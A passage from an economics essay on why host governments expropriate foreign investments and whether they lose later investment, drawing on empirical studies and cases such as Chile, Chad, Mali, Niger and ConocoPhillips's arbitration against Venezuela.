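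According to Kennedy, 19 of the 28 regimes came to power through a coup, a revolution or a violent struggle for independence. Seven others, including Allende's government in Chile, won power through elections or a popular anti-colonial movement. He regards the remaining two, Morocco and Trinidad and Tobago, as doubtful cases. In nearly all the former colonies on the list, foreign firms dominated sectors such as banking and natural resources when the regime took over. A leader who had just overthrown a government he considered illegitimate also had little respect for the contracts it had signed. In the models' terms, such a leader may put almost no value on the arrangement with the investor, whatever the country stands to lose.

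Kennedy compared Allende with Goulart in Brazil, Perón in Argentina and Paz in Bolivia to isolate the effect of foreign ownership. All four were attracted to state ownership of major industries, and the army at first deferred to each of them, but only Allende seized foreign firms across the whole economy. Kennedy's explanation is that foreigners still owned copper, Chile's most important industry, whereas the other three countries had already nationalised their resource industries or had never let foreigners dominate them. He takes this as evidence that governments seize property in reaction to dependence on outsiders. The simpler explanation that Allende had more foreign property to seize fits the comparison equally well.

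Kobrin had concluded that ideological mass expropriation occurred in only a small minority of the countries that forced firms to divest, and that governments elsewhere used seizure as one of several ways to control foreign companies. This is compatible with Kennedy's result, because most expropriating governments were selective but a few that were not carried out most of the seizures. A theory that assumes host governments weigh the consequences of seizure may therefore describe most expropriating governments well but fail to explain most expropriations.

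Seizures by one government also prompted or pressured others to follow, a "demonstration effect" for which Kennedy cites Kobrin's study of the oil industry. According to a United Nations report on sovereignty over natural resources, foreign majority ownership or control of oil facilities was normal in the countries of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, in 1970 but had become the exception by mid-1974.

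### Decline and partial return

Expropriation began to increase in the mid-1960s, peaked in the 1970s and dropped sharply between 1980 and 1985. Kennedy reports that Kobrin gave four reasons for the decline. Governments had already nationalised nearly all of their mining and oil by 1976. Memories of colonial rule had faded. Officials had become skilled enough to regulate foreign firms without owning them. And after the oil shocks, heavily indebted countries needed foreign capital too much to risk deterring investors.

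Only the last of these corresponds to the threat in Thomas and Worrall's model. If governments stopped because little remained to seize, the decline would not show whether that threat deters anyone. Thomas and Worrall add that a glut of primary products in the 1980s made foreign mines and oil fields less tempting. Firms had also adapted their contracts. Some took less than half of the shares in a new project, and others accepted a gradual transfer of ownership, which gave the host less reason to seize the business. The Andean Pact countries, for example, required new foreign firms to sell 51 per cent of their shares within fifteen to twenty years.

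Two forecasts from the early 1990s disagreed about whether expropriation would return. Michael Minor's *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* (1994) extended Kobrin's data to 1992. Minor thought expropriation was unlikely to return soon, because many developing countries had adopted protections for foreign investors and governments that were selling state companies would have little wish to buy or seize new ones. Kennedy expected a resurgence. He thought that a country's need for outside capital could provoke a radical reaction if its people blamed foreign banks and companies for their hardship, particularly once privatisation had returned oil, communications and banking to foreign ownership.

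Hajzler and Rosborough's data for 1990 to 2014 support Minor's account of the 1990s and, at least on the outcome, Kennedy's account of the following decade. Using Kobrin's definition of an act, they find 162 acts in 44 countries, only 46 of them in the seventeen years to 2006 and 116 in the next eight. The number rose until 2010 and then declined.

| Count | Period | Acts | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
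| Kennedy | 1960–85 | 598 | 23 |
| Hajzler and Rosborough, first part | 1990–2006 | 46 | 2.7 |
| Hajzler and Rosborough, second part | 2007–14 | 116 | 14.5 |

The risk to any one firm fell by more than the table suggests, because foreign companies owned far more in developing countries in 2010 than in 1975. Some of the increase since the 1990s may reflect better records, because Hajzler and Rosborough searched international news media and published arbitration claims, and investors filed many more such claims after 2000 than before. But a fivefold rise is probably too large for better records to explain all of it.

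Venezuela committed almost a quarter of the 162 acts, but the pattern over time and across industries looks much the same without it. Mining, oil and other resource industries account for 44 per cent of the acts, and public utilities for another 11 per cent. Both shares exceed those industries' shares of output in developing countries. Their shares of foreign-owned businesses would be a better comparison, because foreign ownership may be more common in industries such as mining. Still, one would expect this concentration if sunk assets that the host can run are the hardest to protect.

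### Prices and the temptation to seize

Several studies find that governments seize mines and oil fields more often when prices are high. Duncan (2006), in *Price or politics*, built a database of mining expropriations in developing countries that export minerals. He found that seizures coincided with price booms, and found no link to political or economic crises except at independence. Expropriations in Australia and Canada also took place during booms, which suggests that the motive is not limited to poor countries. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied oil industries worldwide from 1960 to 2006 and found nationalisation more likely when the oil price was high. Hajzler and Rosborough's series also broadly follows mineral and energy prices.

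This agrees with Thomas and Worrall's prediction that the host is most tempted when output is most valuable. But in their model the firm responds by promising the host more, and the seizure never happens. In the earlier plant example, the host's 20 a year is worth 200 to it, so it does not seize the output of 150. If the price doubles for one year, the host can seize 300, while the old terms are still worth only 200. The firm could prevent the seizure by paying the host 120 that year instead of 20, and still keep 180. A seizure therefore happens only if something blocks the extra payment, such as a fixed contract, a firm that misjudges the government, or a government that does not believe the firm's accounts.

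Giving the host a fixed share of output solves only part of the problem. If the host's 20 were a share of the 150, a permanent doubling of the price would raise its payments to 40 a year, worth 400, so it would have no reason to seize 300. If the price doubled for only one year, the host would get 40 now and 20 a year after that, worth 220, so it would seize the 300. Short spikes are more dangerous than lasting increases under such a contract because they raise what the host can take today without raising the later payments it would lose.

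In Guriev and colleagues' model, a government nationalises a foreign oil company when the oil price is high, even though doing so is inefficient. The price evidence also has a second possible explanation. A boom gives exporting governments more cash, so they need less future capital from the investor. This improves their outside option just as the oil field becomes more valuable, and prices alone cannot separate the two effects.

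Prices don't fully explain the pattern after 2010 either. Oil averaged more than $100 a barrel in each year from 2011 to 2013, yet Hajzler and Rosborough's count was already falling. By then, Venezuela and Bolivia had taken much of what their governments wanted, so Kobrin's explanation for the earlier decline may apply again on a smaller scale.

### Weak institutions, democracy and bribes

Researchers disagree more about politics than about prices. Guriev and colleagues find that weak political institutions make nationalisation more likely. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, they add that the result holds whether they measure the legal limits on a country's leader or its level of democracy. It also holds within a single country over time, so it does not simply reflect permanent differences between countries such as Norway and Libya. For minerals, however, Duncan finds that democratic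 governments are more likely to expropriate.

The two samples cover different industries, and democracy may both prevent and encourage expropriation. Courts and parliaments can stop a president from seizing an oil company, but voters who resent foreign owners can also push a government to expropriate, as they did in Chile. Hajzler and Rosborough analysed all industries after 1990 and found no detectable relationship between democratic accountability and expropriation. A country's dependence on exports also made no measurable difference, although one might expect exporters to fear retaliation.

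Their own explanation combines poor protection of investors with corruption. They used a 12-point rating of investment risk and a 6-point rating of corruption, both from a commercial risk-rating firm, in a regression for count data. Their fullest version covers 85 countries in five-year periods. Where corruption was rated 5 out of 6, each additional point of investment risk was associated with about 93 per cent more acts of expropriation. At the average corruption level of about 3.5, the increase was around 28 per cent. Below that level, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

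Corruption by itself did not distinguish the countries that expropriated from those that did not. Their average corruption scores were 3.65 and 3.67, respectively. The expropriating countries were not poorer, and they typically had more foreign direct investment to seize, worth about $330 a person compared with about $180 in the others, though both groups varied widely.

Another problem is that Hajzler and Rosborough compare seizures with risk scores from the same five years, so a government that seizes a mine in the first year may receive a worse score for the rest of the period. Part of the measured effect could therefore be the effect of seizures on scores.

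They explain the role of corruption with an extension of Thomas and Worrall's model. Because the risk of seizure keeps early investment below the efficient level, a corrupt official can take a bribe to let the firm invest more than the public knows about. In the square-root example, the safe investment in the first year is 0.103, and its output of 0.320 exactly equals what the host expects from later years. If the firm secretly invests 0.25, its output is 0.5 and its profit rises by about 0.03, from which it can pay the official. But if an honest government takes office before the firm has removed the output, it will seize the 0.5, because that is more than the 0.320 it would lose in later years.

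In this model, seizures occur only after a corrupt deal, but a public that suspects corruption is more tempted to seize even where no such deal took place. Hajzler and Rosborough point to similar cases. In 2013 Guinea took back iron ore rights from the mining company BSGR amid allegations that its former dictator had issued them for bribes. Before nationalising the oil industry, Bolivia's president called many contracts that earlier governments had signed illegal and unconstitutional. A government that wants the asset anyway also has reason to make such accusations, so they are weak evidence of motive unless a court has convicted someone of paying the bribes, as in one Venezuelan case.

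Terms that favour the foreign company may raise the risk of expropriation even when they are honestly agreed. Hajzler and Rosborough cite Mahdavi's finding that expropriation in the oil industry was more likely where the division of revenue favoured the foreign company more strongly. This fits the earlier result that only the host's own share of future gains deters it from seizing the investment.

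### Seizure and default

Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, expected that governments would not tend to seize property at the same times as they defaulted on their debts. A recession can make a government desperate enough to do both, but it also shrinks the profits that the government could seize.

The broad chronology supports the view that states tend to expropriate and default at different times. Expropriation peaked in the 1970s, when commodity prices were high and banks lent freely, and fell just as the debt crisis of the 1980s pushed many developing countries into default. Duncan found no link between mineral seizures and economic crises, which also fits this view. Cuba is a counterexample, because it stopped paying its foreign bonds in the same year that it seized foreign companies. Revolutionary governments may do both at once if they reject all of their predecessors' obligations.

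World totals are weak evidence of whether expropriation and default are related, because different countries may have been responsible for each. A proper test has to match the two by country and year. If governments were in default in 20 per cent of country-years and expropriated in 5 per cent, both would occur together in 1 per cent by chance. A much lower figure would show that governments default and expropriate in response to different circumstances, and a higher one would suggest a common cause such as revolution.

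### Three takeovers since 2022

Hajzler and Rosborough's series ends in 2014, and individual cases since then are not enough to estimate a rate of expropriation. They do show what investors could still withhold from host states.

In Mali, the Canadian company Barrick owned 80 per cent of the Loulo-Gounkoto gold mines and the state owned the rest. The military government introduced a new mining code in 2023 and pressed Barrick for more money. It blocked gold exports and detained Barrick employees in late 2024, and in January 2025 it removed about three tonnes of gold from the site. Barrick then suspended the mines, which deprived Mali of revenue from its largest gold producer. A Malian court put a provisional administrator in charge that June. In November 2025 Barrick announced a settlement that gave it back control, freed its employees and ended its arbitration claim. By then the gold price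 had passed $4,000 an ounce. High prices make a mine more tempting to take, but they also make reduced output more expensive for both sides.

Niger's government, which had come to power in a coup in 2023, nationalised the Somaïr uranium mine in June 2025. The French state-controlled company Orano owned about 63 per cent of the mine but had lost control of operations in December 2024. The government accused Orano of taking more of the uranium than its shareholding justified. The mine was decades old, so Orano had little new investment it could threaten to withhold. It could still make buyers wary by contesting ownership of the uranium. In September 2025 it said that an arbitration tribunal had ordered Niger not to sell the stockpiled uranium. Two months later Niger announced that it was putting Somaïr's uranium on the international market, and the dispute was still unresolved at the end of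 2025.

In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Danish brewer Carlsberg said it would leave Russia. In July 2023, weeks after Carlsberg had agreed to sell its Russian subsidiary Baltika, the Russian state placed Baltika under temporary management. Carlsberg could no longer threaten to stop investing, because it had already stopped. It could still withdraw its international brands, and that October it ended Baltika's licences to brew them, but Baltika had its own breweries and Russian brands. Carlsberg sold the business in December 2024 to a company that two Baltika employees had set up.

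## Whether states that seize lose later investment

In Thomas and Worrall's basic model, a host that seizes the firm's output never receives foreign capital again. Real host states usually receive some, so their loss is the difference between what they received and what they would have received if they had kept their word. Researchers cannot observe the second amount, so they estimate it by comparing a country before and after a dispute, or by comparing investors who had reason to be alarmed with investors who did not.

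### Investment after an arbitration claim

Most of these studies start from arbitration claims, which have dates and public records. In a bilateral investment treaty, two countries promise to protect each other's investors, and a firm can usually take the host country to international arbitration if the host breaks that promise. Claims are an imperfect measure of seizures because many concern a cancelled permit or a disputed price, and some owners of seized property never file one.

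Allee and Peinhardt (2008), in *Contingent Credibility*, compared all countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1984 to 2007. Investment treaties raised foreign direct investment only in countries that did not later face a case at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. Countries that faced a case lost investment, and they lost more if the arbitrators ruled against them.

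A fall in investment after an investor files a claim against a state is hard to interpret, because the claim may not have caused it. *Bilateral Investment Treaties Do Work; Until They Don't* (Aisbett, Busse and Nunnenkamp 2016) gives the example of El Salvador, which faced a claim from a Canadian mining company in April 2009 but had been slipping in international rankings for the rule of law since 2005. Investors may have been reacting to that decline rather than to the claim. But a country that attracts a lot of investment also has more investors who might sue it, so claims can follow a boom and look less harmful than they are.

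Aisbett and colleagues reduced both problems by comparing investors from different countries in the same host country and year. A general worsening of conditions should deter all investors, whereas a treaty claim should matter more to those who had relied on a treaty. Their data cover investment from 39 source countries in 83 low- and middle-income host countries between 1980 and 2010.

In the strictest test, a treaty raised investment from the partner country by about 53 per cent relative to investment from other countries, as long as the host had never faced a claim. After the first claim, the advantage shrank to about 5 per cent. Treaties that took effect after a first claim did not detectably increase investment. These percentages are rough, because nearly 70 per cent of the yearly flows in the data are zero, and a percentage change from zero is undefined.

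Investors without a treaty cut investment by an estimated 2 per cent after a first claim, although the margin of error includes a fall of up to about 24 per cent. In El Salvador, investments from its Central American trade-treaty partners were worth slightly less at the end of 2010 than two years earlier, while investments from Mexico and Panama, which were outside the treaty, had grown by more than 40 per cent.

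This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a host has a single reputation among all foreign investors, because a Mexican firm should take as much warning from a broken promise as a Costa Rican one. Aisbett and colleagues infer that firms from treaty countries had expected the treaty to restrain the government and learned from the claim that it did not. Firms from elsewhere had never counted on that restraint. On this reading, the host loses the extra investment that its promises had attracted, a much milder penalty than the boycott in the model.

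States that expropriate may now lose less later investment than they once did. Kerner and Pelc, in *Do Investor–State Disputes (Still) Harm FDI?* (2021), examined 812 disputes since 1987 and found harm to investment only where the investor alleged direct expropriation, and less harm in those cases than in the past. They argue that claims have become so common, and fail so often, that investors learn little from each one.

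*Effects of Investor-State Dispute Settlements (ISDS) on Foreign Direct Investment (FDI) Flows* (Lavdari and Lavdari, 2024) uses data on more than 100 countries from 2000 to 2020 and reports instead that disputes reduce investment immediately. Both results can be true if a minority of serious cases accounts for the average effect. Kerner and Pelc's distinction is more useful here because direct expropriation is the type of dispute closest to the seizure in the model.

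### Which investors stay away

Wellhausen argues in *The Shield of Nationality* that how other foreign firms react to a broken contract depends on where they come from. Firms that share the victim's nationality tend to see the breach as a warning about their own contracts, while firms from other countries are likely to be indifferent. Compatriots can also turn to the same embassy for help. Her evidence includes investment data and more than 130 interviews with foreign investors in Ukraine, Moldova and Romania.

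If she is right, a host with investors from many countries can break a contract with one of them and put little later investment at risk. If a host receives 100 units of new foreign investment a year and firms from one country supply 80, breaking a contract with one of those firms puts 80 at risk. If ten countries supply 10 each, the same breach puts only 10 at risk, and the host can still attract capital from the other nine.

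The data Aisbett and colleagues collected cannot confirm or refute that states that seize investments lose later investment. Investment from a source country was lower in the year its own investors brought a claim, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a collapse or a large increase.

A dispute that damages one firm may also create an opening for others in its industry, as Shim, Jung and Owen (2020) point out in *Heterogeneity in How Investors Respond to Disputes*. They study greenfield investment, in which a foreign firm builds a new business instead of buying one, and argue that the balance between the added risk and the new opportunity varies by industry. In the repeated model, a rival willing to enter reduces what the original investor can keep.

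Lenders may not join a boycott either. Jensen, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Crisis and contract breach*, mention Wellhausen's argument that a government's bondholders may welcome a seizure if they expect it to bring in revenue that could repay them.

### The states that held back

All of these studies measure losses in countries that broke commitments to investors or were accused of doing so. The governments that would have lost the most had the strongest reason to keep their commitments. Suppose four governments would each gain 30 by seizing a mine but depend on new foreign capital to different degrees.

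| Host | Gain from seizing | Loss of later investment, in value to the host | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | seizes |
| B | 30 | 15 | seizes |
| C | 30 | 60 | holds back |
| D | 30 | 100 | holds back |

A researcher who measured the losses of A and B perfectly would report an average of 10, which is correct for the states that seized. C and D would have lost an average of 80 if they had seized, and the prospect of that loss protects the mines there. Because the researcher cannot observe that loss, the reported average understates the threat's effect on the states that held back.

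This argument alone is not enough to defend the theory, because we would also see small losses if investors rarely punished governments for seizures. Better evidence would come from governments whose need for capital changed, or that came close to seizing investments and then stopped.

Jensen and colleagues studied 439 expropriations in 80 developing countries from 1971 to 2006, mainly by comparing each country with itself over time. A financial crisis in the previous year was associated with 54 per cent fewer expropriations, and a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, was associated with 39 per cent fewer. They argue that a government short of capital has strong reason not to frighten the people who might supply it. But about two-thirds of investors in a survey they cite thought that a financial crisis raised the risk of expropriation.

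The result is fragile. Most of the expropriations took place in the 1970s, and when Jensen and colleagues controlled for conditions common to all countries in a given year, none of the effects was statistically significant. They also tried to isolate causal effects by using outside influences on crises and lending, such as American interest rates. The estimated effect of a crisis stayed about the same size, but its margin of error grew too large to rule out no effect. A crisis may also reduce expropriation simply because it leaves less profit to take.

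Jensen and colleagues take their evidence on governments that stopped short of expropriation from the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), the World Bank's insurer against political risk. Between 1998 and 2010, MIGA recorded 34 disputes that might have led an insured investor to claim for expropriation or breach of contract. None had led to a claim, usually because the government softened its position. They attribute most of these concessions to concern for the government's reputation or to pressure from the World Bank, the IMF or a powerful country.

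Ordinary investors are unlikely to have the same success, because the investors in these disputes had the World Bank's backing. Luis Dodero-Jordan, a lawyer who worked on many of them, had earlier done the same job for Spain's state insurer. He recalled that many disputes there became claims and that ministers often would not meet him. At MIGA, he said, a minister would usually see him the next day.

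### Ceylon after the aid had gone

The only use of the Hickenlooper Amendment, against Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), shows that a threat can stop deterring seizures once it has been carried out. Ceylon took petrol distribution facilities from Texaco, Esso Standard Eastern and Standard Oil in 1962. The United States suspended aid in 1963, and Ceylon then nationalised most of the remaining business.

Suppose the aid was worth 10 to Ceylon's government and each half of the petrol business was worth 4. Taking either half, or both, would be a mistake if the government lost all the aid as a result. But suppose the government doubted that the United States would act and took the first half, and the United States then withdrew all the aid. The government could now take the second half, gaining 4 and losing nothing more. If the United States had instead withdrawn half the aid and threatened to withdraw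 the rest, the government would have lost 5 by taking the second half and gained only 4.

A partial cut would have had to look believable, and the amendment left the president little room to make one. The United States could still offer to restore the aid it had withdrawn. After the 1965 election, a new government agreed to compensate the companies, and American aid resumed. The aid may not have been decisive, because that government also wanted better relations with the West for other reasons.

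Thomas and Worrall report that similar experiences in Peru and Bolivia persuaded many people that aid sanctions were as likely to endanger American property as to protect it. Congress gradually weakened the amendment and in effect dropped it in 1973. It had already extended the same principle to international development banks through the González Amendment of 1971, which directed the United States to oppose their loans to governments that expropriated American firms. Congress strengthened these rules in 1994.

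Ceylon is a selected case, because the United States had to carry out its threat there only after the threat had failed to deter. Jensen and colleagues quote a history of American trade policy according to which such laws effectively protected investments abroad even though presidents rarely invoked them. That may be true, but the rarity of sanctions is weak evidence for it, because presidents also avoided them for fear of damaging relations with the country concerned.

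### Chad and the World Bank

In Chad, a lender that had set conditions before the investment lost its leverage. The country is poor and landlocked, and its oil had lain undeveloped for three decades. Exporting it required a 1,070-kilometre pipeline to the coast of Cameroon. ExxonMobil, Chevron and Petronas, Malaysia's state oil company, wanted to build the pipeline with the World Bank's participation. According to *Project Financing and Political Risk Mitigation*, the reasoning behind such arrangements is that a host will hesitate to mistreat a project if that would endanger its future loans from the Bank.

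Gould and Winters's *Petroleum blues* describes the Bank as the gatekeeper for the investment. The Bank used that position to bargain over how Chad would spend its share of the revenue. Chad passed a law that reserved most of the money for development and saved part of it in a fund for future generations. New bodies in Chad and abroad were to oversee the spending. Exports began in July 2003.

In December 2005, Chad's parliament abolished the savings fund and loosened the spending rules because the government wanted to buy arms. The Bank's president, Paul Wolfowitz, responded in January by suspending loan payments, which also froze the London account holding Chad's oil revenue. Chad then threatened to halt its oil exports. Mekay (2006) reported for the news agency IPS that Wolfowitz lifted the suspension in late April, three days before the deadline Chad had set.

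Under a new agreement in July 2006, Chad promised to spend 70 per cent of its revenue on priority programmes for reducing poverty. But critics quoted in GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters* objected that Chad had already added arms to the list of priorities and that the agreement did not repair the earlier damage.

Gould and Winters, in *An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad* (2007), explain the Bank's retreat with Vernon's theory and a bargaining model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. In Rubinstein's model, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value with every delay, and the side that loses less by waiting gets more. If both sides value an agreement one round later at 90 per cent of the same agreement now, the side that proposes first gets 53 per cent of the sum. If the other side's figure rises to 98 per cent, the first side gets only 17 per cent. Before the pipeline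 existed, Chad stood to lose its chance of becoming an oil exporter if it delayed. Afterwards it had oil to sell, and a halt in exports would also hurt the companies that had paid for the pipeline.

Later events confirmed that the Bank had little left to withhold. In 2008 it accepted full repayment of its loans and left the project. According to the International Crisis Group, which analyses conflicts, the alternative was a long and uncertain dispute with Chad. The Bank restarted its aid programmes there in 2009. The European Union, another lender, tried to stop Chad from selling part of its crude oil itself, but the oil companies didn't help. The EU gave up in 2010 and also took its money back.

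Chad did not seize the pipeline, so the case is not evidence that the oil companies lost their own protection. They could still operate the wells and sell the oil. The World Bank, by contrast, had supplied its money and approval at the start, and Chad could repay the money once oil was flowing.

*Betting on oil*, a review of the World Bank's fourteen-year effort in Chad, concludes that outside donors are unlikely to overcome the obsolescing bargain in undemocratic states and may even do harm. The MIGA disputes suggest a narrower conclusion, because the Bank succeeded elsewhere. When Benin demanded a large advance payment from a foreign mobile phone company but not from local ones, the Bank threatened to cut off future grants, and the pressure on the company subsided. When Moldova harassed a Spanish electricity company to make it sell to a Russian one, the Bank's president and Spain's prime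 minister wrote to the government, threatening its access to development loans.

Neither government had a new source of oil revenue to replace the Bank's money. The Bank was also asking much less of Benin, which had to give up one unfair charge, than of Chad, which was supposed to give up control of its main income. The Bank's threat to withdraw its programmes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo was harder to believe, because they were important after the civil war and the Bank was reluctant to stop them.

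### Why mines attract investors back

Jensen and Johnston (2011), in *Political Risk, Reputation, and the Resource Curse*, argue that governments of resource-dependent economies are less sensitive to the damage from a bad reputation, and so more likely to break contracts with foreign firms in every sector. Using data from the political risk insurance industry, they found much higher political risk in these economies. The data include states that have not seized investments, since insurers assess those too. But the data may partly reflect insurers' beliefs about resource-rich countries.

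Foreign companies still invest in resources in countries that have recently expropriated. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, reports that resources made up 35 per cent of foreign direct investment in those countries and 16 per cent in other developing countries. One explanation is that hosts attract investors back by offering favourable terms. A mining company must go where the ore is, and a good enough contract can compensate it for the risk of expropriation.

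The percentages alone do not show that mining investment increased. Suppose a country had 100 units of foreign investment, 16 in resources and 84 in everything else. If a seizure left the 16 untouched but cut the 84 to 30, resources would make up 35 per cent of the total. The same figures could therefore arise because manufacturers and banks stayed away, or simply because countries with many foreign mines have more opportunities to seize them.

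If hosts attract investors back with better terms, the seizure costs them revenue that studies of investment flows don't measure. A government that used to keep 60 per cent of a mine's profits might have to accept 45 per cent from the next company. The same amount of capital would arrive, so such a study would find no loss, although the government would have given up 15 per cent of the mine's profits.

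A host seeking investors for roads, airports and power stations has no ore to attract them, and they may have to wait decades for users or the government to repay them. Jensen and colleagues describe how, in 2002, the Philippines expropriated an airport terminal that was partly owned by the German company Fraport and was the largest German investment in the country. The terminal stood unused for years. Germany's ambassador, who took up his post in 2007, called the dispute the largest impediment to bringing in business from German and other European investors. In 2013, the government struggled to find foreign investors for a $12 billion infrastructure programme, a difficulty that Jensen and colleagues attribute partly to the seizure.

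One country's difficulties do not prove that a seizure eleven years earlier caused them, but the case fits the other evidence on which governments have reason to fear losing investment. The threat is most credible against governments that need continuing foreign money for projects without valuable minerals, especially during a crisis or when most of their investors come from one country. Against a government with a rich deposit, the threat depends on no rival company accepting the risk for a larger share of the profit.

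## Treaties, insurance and retained know-how

A government with a rich mine can often find another company to run it, so the first owner needs more protection than the threat not to invest there again. Some companies arrange their business so that the host government still needs them once the plant is running. Others rely on an outsider, such as a foreign court or the World Bank, to make the host pay compensation.

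### Keeping back something the host needs

Thomas and Worrall list several ways for a company to make itself harder to replace. It can put different parts of one activity in different countries, choose technology that is difficult to run without outside help, keep producing new inventions, or hold back a crucial investment.

The chemical companies that Moran studied held back investment by building in stages, and Imperial Oil did the same when it resumed its Cold Lake project in six stages. Building this way costs more. Suppose a chemical works would cost 600 if the firm built it all at once, but 110 for each of six stages, or 660 in total. The firm pays an extra 60 and waits longer for the income from the later stages. In return, the host can at first seize only a plant that cost 110, and would lose the other five stages by doing so.

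After the sixth stage, however, the firm has no further investment to withhold. If the host is sure to seize the works at that point, the firm will not build the sixth stage, and the same reasoning that defeated the ten-year project rules out each earlier stage, back to the first. Staging therefore protects a firm only while the host thinks another stage may follow, so an oil company that can always propose more wells is better protected than a firm building a single dam.

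Keeping processing abroad can protect even a plant that runs only once, because it lowers the value of what the host can seize. In the one-year plant example, the host was due 20, so the firm could safely build if the unfinished goods were worth only 15 to the host. If finishing them abroad adds 8 to the firm's costs, the firm earns 22 instead of the 30 it would earn if it could trust the host and do everything on one site. The host does not have to trust the firm either, because it can demand its 20 before it releases the goods.

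A rival processor weakens the firm's position. If another company would pay the host 30 for the unfinished goods, the firm must match that price, and if the rival would pay more than 42, the firm cannot build at all. Bolivia's tin ores were hard to process, so the former owners' smelters had few rivals.

A firm that keeps innovating makes its plant less attractive to seize, because the plant would go out of date. Suppose a host could earn 50 a year from the plant for ever, which is worth 500 at a discount factor of 0.9. If earnings instead fall by 15 per cent a year because competitors' products keep improving, the plant is worth only about 213. The firm has to keep paying for research to stay ahead, though a car maker would do much of that research anyway. This gives a copper company little protection, because copper does not go out of date.

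Technology that local engineers cannot run may be poorly suited to local wages and skills. Some companies instead respond to the risk of expropriation by taking their money out early. Thomas and Worrall mention contracts with accelerated depreciation, which let a company write off its capital quickly and leave the host with less income in the first years. An oil company can take its money out early by pumping too fast. Hajzler and Rosborough cite a 2014 study by Melek that estimates large productivity losses in Venezuela's oil industry in the years before the nationalisation of 1975.

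### Bringing in someone who can make the host pay

The right to arbitration under an investment treaty is now widespread. Buzdugan (2021), in *The global governance of FDI and the non-market strategies of TNCs*, counts 2,844 bilateral treaties and notes that the number quintupled in the 1990s, to 1,857 by the end of 1999. Many claims go to the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, whose member countries agree to enforce the sums its arbitrators award as if their own courts had ordered them.

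An award can deter seizure without covering the host's whole gain, because the host also loses its future dealings with the firm. In the earlier example of a firm that builds a new plant every year, a host with a discount factor of 0.8 valued the 20 a year it received from the firm at only 100, so it would seize the year's output of 150. Suppose arbitrators would award the firm 130, its share of that output. The award prevents the seizure if it costs the host at least 50 in present value. If the host is certain to pay after four years, the award costs it 53 and it keeps the agreement, but if payment comes after five years, the cost falls to 43 and it seizes. If there is only an even chance that the host will ever pay, the payment has to come within about a year. Interest offsets the delay only if it accrues at the host's own discount rate, here 25 per cent a year.

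With political-risk insurance, by contrast, the firm pays a premium and the insurer covers its loss if the host seizes the investment. This makes the firm more willing to invest, but by itself it imposes no loss on a host that seizes. Insurance is also unavailable where seizure is certain, as in the one-year plant example, because the premium would have to be as large as the loss.

Insurance deters a host country only if the insurer has some power over that country. The World Bank's insurer, MIGA, was new when Thomas and Worrall wrote. They noted that developing countries also contribute to MIGA and so might press one another not to expropriate. They expected this effect to be "marginal". MIGA's later record of 34 disputes without a claim suggests that they were too pessimistic, at least about the projects it chose to insure. MIGA's influence came largely from the Bank's ability to withhold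 future loans, which is again a threat to withhold capital.

The investor's home government can also respond directly by suspending aid or restricting trade. Hajzler and Rosborough recount that when Argentina expropriated assets of the Spanish oil company Repsol in 2012, Spain said it would restrict fuel imports from Argentina, and the European Parliament called for suspending Argentina's tariff concessions.

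### From taking to award in Venezuela

In the early 1990s, Venezuela created new legal and fiscal terms to attract foreign companies to its heavy oil. ConocoPhillips (2026) said in a letter to members of the US Congress that it had relied on those terms when it helped build three projects, Petrozuata, Hamaca and Corocoro. In the summer of 2007, Hugo Chávez's government took the company's entire investment in the projects without paying for it.

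ConocoPhillips is American, but it brought its claim through affiliates under a treaty between Venezuela and the Netherlands, according to Offshore Energy's *Nearly $9 billion win for ConocoPhillips as Venezuela loses arbitration case*. It filed at ICSID in November 2007. The arbitrators ruled in 2013 that the taking was unlawful, and in March 2019 they awarded about $8.7 billion plus interest, later reduced to $8.5 billion. Venezuela asked ICSID to annul the award, but a committee refused in January 2025, more than seventeen years after the taking.

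A second claim moved faster. In 2014 the company brought a contract case against PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, before the International Chamber of Commerce, a private business body that also runs arbitrations. It won about $2 billion in April 2018 and started legal action to enforce the award, including in the Dutch Caribbean. PDVSA agreed to settle that August. Shale Experts reports that PDVSA promised about $500 million within 90 days and the rest over four and a half years, and that ConocoPhillips agreed to suspend enforcement.

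PDVSA then defaulted. *Note 9—Contingencies and Commitments* in ConocoPhillips' annual report for 2025 puts the total received by the end of that year at about $794 million, all of it from the contract award and none from the much larger treaty award. PDVSA agreed to pay while ConocoPhillips was pursuing its assets and stopped paying after ConocoPhillips suspended that pursuit, so the pressure probably mattered. But Venezuela's finances were also collapsing, and American sanctions made payment harder.

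With interest, the company's outstanding claims came to about $12 billion in January 2026. It had collected roughly 6 per cent of the total. Even full payment would be a weak deterrent after such a delay. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, $12 billion paid in 2027 would have been worth about $1.5 billion to the Venezuelan government in 2007.

Other investors have fared little better. In 2019 Reuters counted more than twenty arbitration claims arising from Chávez's nationalisations, most of them unpaid. Small claims can also be hard to collect. *Zurich Airport Seeks To Enforce $19M Award From Venezuela* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the airport operator and a Chilean partner were asking an American judge in November 2026 to enforce their award for a concession that Venezuela had seized in 2005.

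### The fight over Citgo

An investor that wins an arbitration award still has to find assets to seize. Argus Media put the claims against Venezuela at more than $60 billion and noted that the country had fewer and fewer assets abroad. The main one left is Citgo, an oil refiner in Houston that PDVSA owns through an American holding company. A federal court in Delaware has been trying for years to pay creditors by selling the holding company's shares. Offshore Engineer's *ConocoPhillips Wins $8.37B Arbitration Case with Venezuela* describes 18 companies seeking up to $21.3 billion from the sale, with ConocoPhillips the largest claimant.

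In November 2025, the judge approved a $5.9 billion bid from Amber Energy, an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott. That is about 28 per cent of what the 18 companies wanted. The Rio Times' *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (2026) reports that Gold Reserve, a mining company and creditor, asked the court on 30 November 2026 to cancel the sale, because Citgo's profits had risen sharply. The company offered $12.13 billion instead. As of 1 December, the judge had not ruled and the sale had not closed.

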